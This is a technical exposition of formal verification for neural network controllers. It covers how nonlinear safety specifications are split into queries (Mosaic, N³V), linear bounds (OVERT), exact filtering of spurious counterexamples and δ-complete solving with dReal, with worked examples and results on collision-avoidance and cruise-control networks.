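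$$s = \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(a_j \cdot y - b_j)$$

Each term is positive if $y$ breaks the corresponding constraint and zero otherwise. The sum $s$ is therefore zero exactly when $y$ is in the unsafe region, so the verifier only has to decide whether $s$ can be zero.

Because $s$ can test only for "at most", DNNV replaces the strict inequality $a_j \cdot y < b_j$ with $a_j \cdot y \le b_j'$, where $b_j'$ is the largest representable number below $b_j$. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on computer numbers having gaps between them. A solver that works with exact reals could miss a violation where $a_j \cdot y$ lies between $b_j'$ and $b_j$.

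This conversion was useful because verifiers had so little in common. The original ACAS Xu experiments used a custom version of Reluplex for each property. Shriver and colleagues looked at 13 verifiers and 19 benchmarks, which gave 223 verifier-benchmark pairs that might be made to work. DNNV raised the number that worked from 68 to 166 by rewriting properties and simplifying networks.

DNNV requires linear atoms, so it cannot accept the cruise-control query unmodified. The query's logic also shows why expansion can produce too many conjunctions. The envelope lists several permitted options. An action is unsafe if *every* option fails, and an option fails if *any* of its conditions does. The violation is therefore an "and" of several "or"s, and expanding it produces one conjunction for each way of picking one failed condition from every option. With ten options of three conditions each, 30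 atoms become $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ conjunctions, and each further option of the same size triples the number.

### Enumerating conjunctions with a SAT solver

Most of those conjunctions are usually impossible to satisfy. For example, no $y$ is both below ½ and above 1, but multiplying out a formula can still produce that conjunction because the rules don't depend on what the atoms mean. DPLL(T) can find the satisfiable conjunctions without writing out all the others.

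The search loop is the same as for a ReLU network, but here the SAT solver works on the Boolean skeleton of the specification alone. Each assignment it finds corresponds to a conjunction of atoms. If the conjunction passes the arithmetic check, it goes to the network verifier, and the SAT solver adds a clause that prevents it from recurring. The process ends when no assignments are left.

This search does not use the network. The arithmetic solver treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated variables, and the Boolean variables represent atoms of the specification. In NeuralSAT, Duong and colleagues instead use Boolean variables to represent the ReLU states within a single query.

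Property C has four atoms besides the range of $x$: $x \ge \tfrac12$, $y < \tfrac12$, $y < 0$ and $y > 1$. They have 16 possible assignments, 12 of which make the skeleton true. Suppose the SAT solver first proposes one in which $y < \tfrac12$ and $y > 1$ are both true. The arithmetic solver rejects it, and the SAT solver learns that these two atoms cannot both be true. It later learns that $y < 0$ and $y > 1$ cannot both be true either, and that $y < 0$ implies $y < \tfrac12$. Only five assignments then remain, and all of them are possible.

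Enumeration gives five conjunctions, compared with four from expansion, because each assignment gives every atom a truth value. Enumeration therefore splits the case $x \ge \tfrac12$, $y < \tfrac12$ at $y = 0$, although that boundary doesn't matter there. Some SAT solvers can avoid such splits by leaving irrelevant atoms unassigned.

Arithmetic rules out far more combinations in larger specifications. Twenty linear atoms in two variables have $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of true and false. But each atom corresponds to a straight line in the plane, and 20 lines divide the plane into at most 211 pieces, so at most about 0.02% of the combinations are possible.

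An engineer can also reduce the number of cases by choosing the atoms well. The collision-avoidance networks score each of nine advisories, and the highest score wins. Teuber and colleagues initially wrote queries that compared the scores in pairs, which would have made the solver enumerate the 362,880 possible orders of the nine scores, even though only the highest matters. They avoided this by introducing atoms that state directly that a particular score is the highest.

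### The Mosaic procedure

Enumeration still repeats work if the network verifier is a reachability tool. Such a tool computes the set of all outputs that the network can produce from an input region, which can mean following a huge number of activation patterns. Checking whether this set overlaps an unsafe region usually takes much less computation. If the tool receives the unsafe cases one at a time, it recomputes the same set of outputs for each.

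Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram of seven unsafe regions above three input regions. Expansion and plain enumeration both produce seven queries, so the tool processes each input region two or three times, although three queries, one per input region, would be enough. (Teuber and colleagues count three times for two of the regions and twice for the other, which adds up to eight rather than seven.)

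The Mosaic procedure gets to three by enumerating in two stages. An outer loop runs DPLL(T) until it finds a possible conjunction, then fixes the linear atoms that involve only inputs. These atoms define one region of the input space, which the paper calls an *azulejo* (Spanish for a glazed tile). An inner loop then finds every combination of the remaining linear atoms that is possible within that region. Mosaic joins these combinations with "or" to form a single normalized query, blocks the region and returns to the outer loop.

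For property C, the outer loop might start with $x \ge \tfrac12$. The inner loop finds that $y$ may be below $\tfrac12$ or above 1, which gives the first of the two normalized queries above. Blocking $x \ge \tfrac12$ then leaves the outer loop with only $x < \tfrac12$, which gives the second query.

Mosaic reduces the number of arithmetic checks in several ways. It gives the SAT solver dependencies between linear atoms in advance, such as $y < 0$ implying $y < \tfrac12$. It also learns short clauses from failed checks, as ordinary DPLL(T) does, and stores combinations it has already found possible.

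The network verifier cannot take nonlinear atoms as input, so Mosaic adds linear approximations of them to the formula beforehand. It keeps the exact atoms alongside each query to check counterexamples later.

### Equivalence and non-overlap

Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic's queries, taken with their nonlinear atoms and joined by "or", are equivalent to the original formula. If all the queries are unsat, so is the original, and any solution of one query is a solution of the original. Splitting the specification therefore neither hides violations nor creates spurious ones. If a verifier drops the nonlinear atoms, the remaining linear part is a relaxation, which still hides no violations but can allow spurious ones.

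They also prove that no two queries share an input. Any two input regions disagree on at least one atom, which is true throughout one region and false throughout the other, so no point can be in both. This holds even if the SAT solver leaves some atoms undecided, because blocking a region forces every later region to contradict at least one of the values assigned to its atoms.

Because the regions do not overlap, a reachability tool never analyzes the same part of the input space twice. But a specification with many input atoms can still split that space into thousands of regions, and the verifier has to process each one.

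### How many queries remain

Teuber and colleagues counted the conjunctions and queries for two versions of the cruise-control specification and for eight collision-avoidance networks, one for each previous advisory. The table shows four of these ten specifications. The counts include the atoms added by the linear approximation.

| Specification | Propositionally possible conjunctions | Feasible conjunctions | Mosaic queries | Solver calls |
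|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 | 261 |
| After "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 | 11,400 |
| After "strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min" | 18.2 trillion | 76,000 | 21,800 | 88,500 |
| After "strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min" | 39 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 | 78,500 |

A conjunction is "propositionally possible" if it makes the Boolean skeleton true, whether or not any numbers satisfy it. It is feasible if it also passes the arithmetic check. The last specification has the most propositionally possible conjunctions, but the "strengthen climb" case above it has more feasible ones, needs more queries and takes more solver calls.

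Teuber and colleagues obtained the figure of 39 trillion with a model counter, a program that computes how many assignments satisfy a Boolean formula without listing them. They did not get it by running DNNV, which would have rejected the nonlinear atoms. They present the figure as an upper bound on the number of conjunctions an expansion could produce, and note that DNNV's rewriting rules might generate fewer. The gap could be large, since for property C the same kind of count gives 12, while expansion produces only four conjunctions.

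Even so, a method that had to check anything like 39 trillion conjunctions would be impractical. At a millisecond each, the checks would take more than 1,200 years. The Boolean structure had already ruled out nearly all of the about $10^{33}$ combinations of true and false for this specification's 110 atoms.

The paper's main text compares the 39 trillion conjunctions with the 19,000 queries, which makes Mosaic's grouping look more powerful than it is. Almost all of the reduction comes from discarding impossible conjunctions, which plain DPLL(T) enumeration also does. Grouping reduces the count from 66,700 to 19,000, a factor of 3.5. Across the specifications Teuber and colleagues counted, this factor ranges from about 3.4 to 5.8.

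The number of solver calls also supports this. For the last specification, Mosaic made only 78,500 arithmetic checks to find 66,700 feasible conjunctions, so it can't have spent much time on infeasible ones.

### When plain enumeration is enough

Grouping saves no work if each input region has only one unsafe case, because each query then contains a single conjunction. Teuber and colleagues describe a formal version of this, in which Mosaic treats every atom as a linear input atom and becomes ordinary DPLL(T) enumeration.

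Many standard properties are so simple that even expansion is enough. A robustness property requires the network to give the same classification to every input in a small box. Its violation is one box and an "or" over the rival classes, so the query is already normalized. One ACAS Xu property that Shriver and colleagues list requires that a certain output is not greater than all the others, so its violation is a single conjunction.

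For the harder specifications, the benefit of grouping depends on the network verifier. Teuber and colleagues used nnenum, a reachability tool, which can reuse the reachable outputs it computes for a region to check any number of unsafe cases. A search-based verifier like Reluplex uses the output condition to prune its search, so less of its work on one unsafe case applies to the next, and grouping probably saves it less time.

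Teuber and colleagues did not time plain enumeration, but their results allow a rough estimate. The complete analysis of the last network in the table took 3.66 hours, or about 0.7 seconds per query. If each of the 66,700 conjunctions took that long, the total would be about 13 hours, which is slow but feasible. For cruise control, running 86 queries instead of 20 would make little difference. Plain enumeration also has an advantage when the user wants only one counterexample, because it can pass each conjunction to the verifier without first collecting the other unsafe cases for the same inputs.

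## Spurious counterexamples from linear approximation

A linear verifier cannot accept nonlinear atoms, even after the specification is split into conjunctions. A tool can drop these atoms or replace them with linear bounds. Either way, the verifier may return points that satisfy the weaker query but not the original one.

### Property B with linear bounds

The small network $y = |x|$ satisfies Property B, $y \ge x^2$. If a tool drops the violation condition $y < x^2$, every allowed input counts as a counterexample.

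A linear bound is only slightly better at first. Over the whole range, the best upper line for $x^2$ is the constant 1. The violation condition becomes $y < 1$, so the verifier may return $x = 0$ with $y = 0$. This counterexample is spurious because it doesn't satisfy the original condition, $y < x^2$. Spurious counterexamples also exist at every other $x$ strictly between −1 and 1.

Shorter ranges allow tighter bounds. Between two points $a$ and $b$, the best upper line for $x^2$ is the chord that joins the parabola's values at the two ends:

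$$x^2 \le (a + b)\,x - ab$$

Splitting the range at 0 proves the property, as it did when the square was part of the network, because the network's output equals the chord on each side, $-x$ to the left of 0 and $x$ to the right.

Splitting at 0.5 works less well. On the right-hand piece, the chord is $1.5x - 0.5$, and $x < 1.5x - 0.5$ only when $x > 1$, so that piece is safe. On the left-hand piece, from −1 to 0.5, the chord is $0.5 - 0.5x$. At $x = 0$ it equals 0.5, which is above the network's output of 0, so the tool reports $x = 0$ again.

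Further splits don't necessarily help. On any piece with 0 in its interior, $a$ is negative and $b$ is positive, so the chord's value at 0, $-ab$, is positive, and $x = 0$ stays spurious until a split falls exactly on 0. A tool that first splits at 0.5 and then keeps halving the piece around 0 will split at −0.25, 0.125, −0.0625 and so on, but never at 0.

The difficulty arises because the specification has no slack. If it were $y \ge x^2 - 0.01$, the tool would finish after the split at −0.0625, because the chord's value at 0 would then be less than 0.01.

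### How OVERT bounds a curve

Real specifications contain more complicated expressions than $x^2$, and these also need lines to approximate them. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that finds these lines automatically. The algorithm is designed for networks that control physical systems over several time steps.

OVERT first rewrites an expression so that each nonlinear part has only one variable. One of the paper's examples is $\sin(x^2 + y - \log z)$, which becomes

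$$w_1 = x^2, \quad w_2 = w_1 + y, \quad w_3 = \log z, \quad w_4 = w_2 - w_3, \quad w_5 = \sin w_4$$

The sum and the difference are linear, so only the square, the logarithm and the sine need bounds. A product of two variables $x$ and $y$ becomes $\exp(\log x + \log y)$ after a change of variables that makes both factors positive.

OVERT then divides each curve into parts that bend upwards and parts that bend downwards. Where a curve bends upwards, chords lie above it and tangents lie below it. Where it bends downwards, chords lie below it and tangents above. The user chooses the number of line segments, and OVERT places the break points between them to minimize the area between the bound and the curve. For a bound made of chords, the curve's slope at each break point must equal the slope of the line joining the curve's points at the neighbouring break points (or at the ends of the range).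 For $x^2$, this makes the break points evenly spaced.

For property B, two segments put the break point at 0, and this split proves the property. Three segments put the break points at $-\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac13$, so the chord over the middle part is the constant $\tfrac19$, and $x = 0$ is a spurious counterexample again. The bound is tighter on average, since the area between it and the parabola falls from about 0.33 to about 0.15, but the proof fails because the bound is looser at $x = 0$.

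OVERT also shifts every bound away from the curve by a small gap $\varepsilon$, so that floating-point errors cannot push the bound across the curve. This keeps unsat answers sound but creates spurious counterexamples to property B. With two segments, the violation condition becomes $|x| < |x| + \varepsilon$, which is true everywhere. Adding segments confines the spurious counterexamples to small neighbourhoods of −1, 0 and 1 but never eliminates them.

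Looseness also builds up over time steps. After each step, a tool can enclose the reachable states in a simple shape, such as a box, and start the next step from there. This is fast, but the box includes states the system can't reach, and the next box is computed from those as well. Alternatively, the tool can keep the constraints of all the steps in one query. This gives fewer spurious counterexamples, but the query soon becomes too large to solve. Sidrane and colleagues combine the two approaches by computing boxes for most steps and solving a query covering several steps at chosen intervals.

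### Bounds as extra atoms

Teuber and colleagues' tool N³V uses a modified version of OVERT to compute the linear atoms it adds to a query.

The cruise-control condition $p \ge v^2/(2B)$ shows how this works. It requires the gap $p$ to be at least the stopping distance. Let $B$ be 100 and let the closing speed $v$ lie between 0 and 100. Teuber and colleagues give a simple bound with two cases, which for these numbers is

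$$(v > 50 \wedge p \ge 50)\ \vee\ (v \le 50 \wedge p \ge 12.5)$$

The stopping distance is 50 at speed 100 and 12.5 at speed 50, so any state that meets this condition has room to brake. The condition is stricter than the original. A looser counterpart uses the shortest stopping distance in each case:

$$(v > 50 \wedge p \ge 12.5)\ \vee\ (v \le 50 \wedge p \ge 0)$$

Every state with room to brake meets the looser condition, but so do some states without enough room. At a speed of 80 and a gap of 20, the stopping distance is 32 and a crash is unavoidable, yet the looser condition requires only a gap above 12.5. If a verifier reports a wrong decision in this state, the counterexample is spurious because the state is not an allowed input. The tangent to $v^2/200$ at $v = 75$ would exclude this state, because its value at $v = 80$ is 31.875, just below the true stopping distance.

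N³V adds both kinds of bound as implications, so that the stricter condition implies the original atom and the original atom implies the looser one. Both implications hold throughout the given range, so adding them doesn't change the query's solutions. When N³V removes the nonlinear atoms before calling the linear verifier, the linear bounds remain and limit the search.

The same bounds apply over the whole input range. Teuber and colleagues considered approximating each input region separately, but the approximations of the regions where an atom is true and where it is false would then overlap in a strip along the curve, and the verifier would analyze that strip twice.

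OVERT writes a bound with several segments using "max" and "min", which linear verifiers do not accept in a specification. If the segments depend on one variable, N³V splits the bound into cases at the break point. If they depend on several variables, N³V replaces the maximum of two linear functions with a single linear function that lies above both, which can make the bound much looser. For example, it replaces $\max(x, -x)$ on the range from −1 to 1 with the constant 1, although the true value at $x = 0$ is 0.

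### Checking a whole region exactly

Running the network on a reported point and evaluating the original condition shows whether that point is spurious, but the result may differ for nearby points.

Suppose the specification for the small network were $y \ge 2x^2$. This is false because at $x = 0.75$ the output is 0.75, but $2x^2$ is 1.125. The best linear upper bound on $2x^2$ over the whole range is 2, so a verifier using it might report $x = 0.25$ as a counterexample, even though the output there is 0.25 and $2x^2$ is only 0.125. A tool that discarded this point and declared the network safe would miss the real violation at $x = 0.75$.

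Teuber and colleagues check a whole region around each reported input at once. In this region, called a counterexample region, the network is one affine function. To find the region, a tool runs the network on the reported input, records the state of every ReLU and collects the linear inequalities that keep those states the same. It then replaces the network with the affine function and uses an SMT solver to check whether any point in the region violates the original nonlinear condition.

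For property B, suppose the linear verifier reports $x = 0.5$. The first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, so the region is the interval from 0 to 1 and the network there is $y = x$. The question for the SMT solver is

$$0 \le x \le 1 \ \wedge\ x < x^2$$

This has no solution. A report of $x = -0.5$ leads to the other half, where $y = -x$:

$$-1 \le x \le 0 \ \wedge\ -x < x^2$$

This has no solution either, because $x^2 + x$ is positive only if $x$ is above 0 or below −1. The two regions cover the whole range, so the method proves property B even though the property has no slack. For the false specification $y \ge 2x^2$, the same method searches for an $x$ between 0 and 1 with $x < 2x^2$, and the solver can return $x = 0.75$.

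The hidden units and the output have disappeared from these questions, and only the input is left. Teuber and colleagues state the general rule as a lemma. Let $R$ be a region, $\omega$ the network's affine function on it, and $q_\ell$ and $q_n$ the linear and nonlinear parts of the query. Then $R$ contains a genuine counterexample if and only if

$$x \in R \ \wedge\ y = \omega(x) \ \wedge\ q_\ell(x, y) \ \wedge\ q_n(x, y)$$

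is satisfiable. Since $\omega(x)$ can take the place of $y$, the formula has only as many variables as the network has inputs. According to Teuber and colleagues, its size does not depend on the network at all. That is certainly true of the number of variables, though each ReLU can add an inequality to the description of $R$.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, N³V discards the region and checks the next one. Its linear verifier, nnenum, can list every counterexample region of a query. A tool with a different complete verifier can exclude each region from the allowed inputs after checking it, then run the verifier again to find another counterexample. A network has finitely many activation patterns, and polynomial arithmetic is decidable, so the process always ends. Teuber and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete, meaning that it returns "unsafe" exactly when a real violation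 exists.

The worst case is also much better than for a direct encoding of the whole network. With $M$ atoms, $N$ ReLUs and $I$ inputs, the two bounds on running time are

$$2^{\,M + N + 2^{I}} \quad\text{for filtering}, \qquad 2^{\,M + 2^{\,N + I}} \quad\text{for the direct encoding}$$

For ACC_Large, which has 256 ReLUs and two inputs, the exponent is $M + 260$ for filtering and $M$ plus a 78-digit number for the direct encoding. Filtering still takes exponential time in the number of ReLUs, as every known method does in the worst case, but only the inputs contribute to the double exponential. Filtering therefore suits controllers, which often have few inputs, but would be a poor fit for an image classifier with hundreds of pixels.

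Individual checks can still be slow. When Teuber and colleagues analyzed their zeppelin controller, they limited the SMT solver to four seconds per region. The run took 4.1 hours and found 72 regions with concrete counterexamples. Its two bottlenecks were the SMT search and constructing the linear bounds. If the solver times out on a region, a tool has to keep that region on the list as potentially unsafe.

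### The cost of filtering

Teuber and colleagues measured the effect of the linear bounds on three cruise-control networks: ACC_Large, its retrained version, and a smaller 128-ReLU network called ACC. They dropped the nonlinear atoms in one run and used OVERT's bounds at three settings in the others, with higher settings giving finer approximations. The times are for complete runs, and the count of spurious regions is for ACC_Large.

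| Treatment of nonlinear atoms | Spurious regions filtered | ACC_Large | Retrained | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 5,658 | 228 s | 277 s | 65 s |
| Bounded, setting 1 | 1,889 | 87 s | 124 s | 47 s |
| Bounded, setting 2 | 5,604 | 300 s | 70 s | 53 s |
| Bounded, setting 3 | 1,306 | 139 s | 102 s | 92 s |

Each check is fast here. Even if filtering had taken all 228 seconds of the first run, the average would have been about 0.04 seconds per region. N³V runs these checks with Z3, which stopped without an answer after 510 seconds when given all of ACC_Large as one formula.

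The coarsest bounds are useful. On ACC_Large, they removed two-thirds of the spurious regions and more than halved the running time. The benefit was smaller on ACC, which has fewer ReLUs and so produces fewer regions to filter.

Beyond that, finer bounds have no consistent effect. Setting 2 was slower on ACC_Large than using no bounds and left nearly as many spurious regions, but it was the fastest choice for the retrained network. Setting 3 gave the fewest spurious regions on ACC_Large but took 52 seconds longer than setting 1.

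Teuber and colleagues suspect two causes. First, finer bounds have more pieces and so produce more queries, each with its own overhead. This could explain why setting 3 was slower than setting 1 despite having less to filter. Second, N³V replaces a maximum with a single linear function, which may make a finer bound looser overall.

The jump from 1,889 to 5,604 regions must come from looser bounds or something similar, since overhead alone creates no counterexamples. For property B, moving from two segments to three shifted the break point away from where it was needed, which suggests another possible cause. The count may also exaggerate the difference, because N³V may filter the same affine piece of the network several times if finer bounds cut it across several queries. Teuber and colleagues did not investigate further and used setting 1 for their other comparisons.

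### The collision-avoidance networks

Filtering changed the verdict in the collision-avoidance study. The study used eight networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network has 270 ReLUs and picks the next advisory from the aircraft's relative height, vertical speed and the time left before a possible collision. Teuber and colleagues asked whether a network can cause a near mid-air collision from a state where a collision is still avoidable. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They considered intruders in level flight and left out the "clear of conflict" advisory.

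| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
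| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

For the "do not climb" network, all of the linear verifier's apparent violations were spurious, but only the SMT checks showed this. Without these checks, a tool would have had to call a safe network unsafe or leave its safety undecided. Teuber and colleagues conclude that an earlier analysis of these networks, which relied on handmade approximations, could not have proved this one safe. The whole run took 21 minutes, including the time to filter out spurious violations.

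The other six networks have real defects. In one case, the system had told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, but the network then reversed this to a strong descent, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. Without filtering, the verdict for these networks would have been the same, but the map of unsafe states would have been wrong. That error matters if engineers use the map to decide where a backup controller should take over or which situations to train on, as Teuber and colleagues did for ACC_Large.

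The "safe" results apply only to level flight. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for the "do not climb" and "do not descend" networks too.

### Refining the approximation

In abstraction refinement, a tool tightens the approximation and tries again whenever it gets a spurious counterexample, instead of checking each region exactly. Pulina and Tacchella's early sigmoid verifier worked this way, and incremental linearization does something similar inside an exact solver.

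Branch and bound is now the most common approach for neural networks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) gives an example in which one subproblem has a lower bound of −1.4. Its candidate counterexample is genuine on the real network, so the search stops instead of splitting again.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α-β-CROWN uses linear bounds to verify nonlinear specifications. The user writes the property as $F(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in a box, where $F$ can combine the network with other nonlinear functions. To prove the property, the verifier keeps splitting the box into smaller ones until an affine lower bound on $F$ is positive on each. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, so the verifier can make the boxes small enough for even coarse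 bounds to work.

Property B does not fit this form because $F$ would be $y - x^2$, which is zero at −1, 0 and 1, making the strict inequality false there. An engineer could use the verifier to prove $F(x) > -0.001$ instead, but that is a weaker property, and exact filtering does not need this margin. Most useful specifications probably have some margin at nearly every input, which would help explain why branch-and-bound verifiers did so well on the nonlinear cruise-control benchmark in 2026.

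Some refinement methods simplify the network itself. Suppose a network has two inputs $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v - u)$$

which equals $|u - v|$. A tool can merge the two hidden units by keeping the larger weight for each input and adding the output weights together. The result is

$$y' = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v)$$

Since $u$ and $v$ are never negative, $y'$ is never smaller than $y$, so any upper limit the tool proves for $y'$ also holds for $y$. The simplified network has half as many ReLUs and is enough to prove that $y$ never exceeds 5. If the tool tried to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1, it would first get a spurious counterexample at $u = v = 1$, where $y'$ is 4 but $y$ is 0. It would then separate the merged units and repeat the check.

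This kind of refinement must end, because the tool returns to the original network after finitely many steps. Refining linear bounds on a curve has no such end point, because finitely many straight segments can get ever closer to the parabola but never match it exactly.

Better bounds can still reduce the number of refinements. OVERT handles products poorly because it writes $xy$ as $\exp(\log x + \log y)$, which requires bounding three curves for each product. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) extends OVERT to functions of several variables. Its running example is a car whose position changes by $v\cos\theta$ at each step, where $v$ is its speed and $\theta$ its steering angle. The method combines OVERT's bounds for functions of one variable into polyhedra that enclose the whole expression, then encodes the polyhedra and the network together as mixed-integer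 linear programs.

On a set of benchmarks, the method outperformed the earlier OVERT-based verifier and CORA, a leading tool that propagates sets of states through the system. Akinwande and colleagues show that the enclosures can be as tight as the user likes, but they are still relaxations, so a property with no slack can produce spurious counterexamples at any finite level of tightness.

Vertovec and colleagues use a similar geometric idea for barrier functions. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents). For each product, they take a weighted average of the two McCormick lower bounds, which gives them some freedom to choose a better bound.

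### Highway driving and simulated crashes

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies N³V, now called NCubeV, to networks that drive a car on a highway. At each decision, the network chooses to brake, coast or accelerate. As in the cruise-control study, the specification comes from a proof that certain decisions keep the car safe forever, whatever the car in front does within its physical limits.

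The tool took 3.6 hours to return 14,917 counterexample regions for the first network, each with a representative input that violates the specification. Prebet and colleagues replayed these inputs in the simulator used for training and saw 538 crashes. When they made the car in front brake hard, the number rose to 3,593.

The inputs that caused no crash are genuine counterexamples. They violate the specification, which requires safety against the worst behaviour of the other car, and a simulated driver who rarely brakes hard does not test that requirement. The rarity of hard braking also explains why the network is unsafe, since its training included few emergency stops.

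Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where the other cars often braked suddenly. The network drove without a crash from 1,000 random starting points, but NCubeV found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Replaying them produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking.

In 181 of the ordinary cases and 40 of the emergency ones, the car crashed even if it braked as hard as it could, which the proof had ruled out. These crashes occurred because the simulator moves the cars forward in short time steps and simplifies the motion within each step. With shorter steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, while those caused by the network's decisions remained in almost every case.

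## Spurious counterexamples from solvers that loosen constraints

A solver can report spurious counterexamples even if it never replaces a curve with straight lines. dReal works directly with products, sines and exponentials, but it may accept a point that slightly violates the constraints. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) developed the theory behind this approach in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*.

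### Two answers that can both be true

The user chooses a small positive number δ, such as 0.001. The loosened query allows each constraint to be violated by up to δ, so $t = 0$ becomes $|t| \le \delta$ and $t > 0$ becomes $t > -\delta$. The solver then returns either unsat, which means that the original query has no solution, or δ-sat, which means that the loosened query has one.

Loosening the constraints keeps every solution of the original query, so an unsat answer still proves that the original has none. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal can also produce a logical proof that a separate program can check. A δ-sat answer is weaker than sat because the original query may have no solution. If only the loosened query has a solution, unsat and δ-sat are both correct, and the solver may return either. Gao, Avigad and Clarke's companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals*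 (2012), calls this case the "grey area". A solver is δ-complete if it always finishes with a correct answer of unsat or δ-sat.

### How dReal searches

dReal uses DPLL(T) with interval constraint propagation as its theory solver. This method starts with a box, which gives a range for every variable, and tries to shrink it. Gao and colleagues give the example of $x = y^2$, with $x$ between 1 and 2 and $y$ between 0 and 4. If $y$ were 2 or more, $y^2$ would be at least 4, which is out of reach for $x$, so the solver cuts the range of $y$ to between 0 and 2. This step is called pruning. When pruning makes no more progress, the solver splits the box in two and works on each half.

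If the solver discards every box, it returns unsat. If it cannot discard a box narrower than a preset width, it returns δ-sat. The width must be small enough that every function in the query changes by less than δ across such a box, which guarantees that the points inside satisfy the loosened constraints.

For property B of the small network, $y$ always equals $|x|$, so the query needs only one variable:

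$$-1 \le x \le 1 \ \wedge\ x^2 - |x| > 0$$

On the box from 0.4 to 0.6, $x^2$ is at most 0.36 and $|x|$ is at least 0.4, so $x^2 - |x|$ is negative and the solver discards the box. On the box from −0.01 to 0.01, $x^2$ can be as large as 0.0001 and $|x|$ as small as 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms separately, so it cannot rule out a difference of 0.0001. Any smaller box around 0 has the same problem, and the solver eventually returns δ-sat.

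### Why loosening makes sines and exponentials decidable

Numerical calculation can show that two quantities differ, but it can't confirm that they are equal, however many digits it computes. This is one obstacle to deciding formulas with sines exactly. A δ-complete solver avoids it because it never has to distinguish "equal" from "almost equal".

In their proof, Gao and colleagues first rewrite every constraint as an equation of the form $f = 0$. They then lay a grid over the box, fine enough that each function changes by less than δ/4 between any point and a nearby grid point. A computer evaluates the functions at every grid point with an error below δ/8.

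- If the constraints hold to within δ/2 at some grid point, the true values are within 5δ/8 of zero, so the loosened query has a solution.
- If they hold at no grid point, each grid point misses some constraint by at least 3δ/8. Every other point then misses one by at least δ/8, so the original query has no solution.

The grid is finite only if every variable has an upper and a lower limit. The general problem is decidable only with both these limits and the loosened constraints. It is then NP-complete for formulas with sines and exponentials, as is ReLU verification with linear specifications. Differential equations can make it PSPACE-complete.

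### Properties without slack

The loosened violation condition for property B is $x^2 - |x| > -\delta$. At $x = 0$ the left-hand side is 0, so the condition holds for every positive δ. Reducing δ shrinks the neighbourhoods of −1, 0 and 1 where false alarms occur, but does not eliminate the false alarms.

A margin changes this. If the property is $y \ge x^2 - 0.1$, the loosened violation condition is

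$$x^2 - |x| > 0.1 - \delta$$

The left-hand side is never positive, so for any δ below 0.1 the loosened query has no solution, and unsat is the only correct answer.

The threshold of 0.1 assumes that the query substitutes $|x|$ for $y$. If the query instead keeps $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$ as separate variables and writes each ReLU as two cases, the solver also loosens those constraints. The errors add up, so δ has to be below about 0.02 to rule out a spurious counterexample. In a deep network, large weights can magnify the errors from layer to layer.

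How a formula is written can also matter. The violation condition for property B is equivalent to $|x|\,(|x| - 1) > 0$. In this form, the first factor lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 0, so interval arithmetic shows that the product is never positive. A solver that treats the inequality as strict can return unsat without splitting.

### Certificates that vanish at an equilibrium

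A Lyapunov function must be zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, so it has no slack near the target. For example, the system $\dot{x} = -x$ moves steadily towards 0, and $V(x) = x^2$ is a valid certificate for it because $V$ changes at the rate $-2x^2$ along trajectories. The solver looks for a nonzero $x$ with $V(x) \le 0$, and none exists. But the loosened condition $x^2 \le \delta$ holds for every $x$ within $\sqrt{\delta}$ of the target, so the solver can return any nonzero $x$ in that range as a spurious counterexample.

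The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the target from the query. In this example, its radius must be larger than $\sqrt{\delta}$, or about 0.032 for δ = 0.001. Making the ball ten times smaller requires a δ a hundred times smaller. The proof covers only states outside the ball, so it doesn't show that the system settles at the target itself.

### Training a certificate against dReal

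Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a certificate $V$ and a controller together. The training loss penalizes each sample state where $V$ is not positive or does not decrease. After a round of training, dReal searches for a state that violates either condition. If it returns δ-sat, they add the reported state to the training set and continue training. If it returns unsat, both conditions are proved and training ends.

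They set δ to 0.01 during training, then rechecked the final certificates with smaller excluded balls. The table lists the radii of these balls, which follow from the formula in the paper.

| System | State variables | Radius of certified region | Excluded radius | dReal's share of running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Path following | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
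| Ducted fan | 6 | – | 0.1 | 3% |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7% |

For the ducted fan and the robot, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the Lyapunov conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal. An unsat answer to the relaxed query proves only these weaker conditions.

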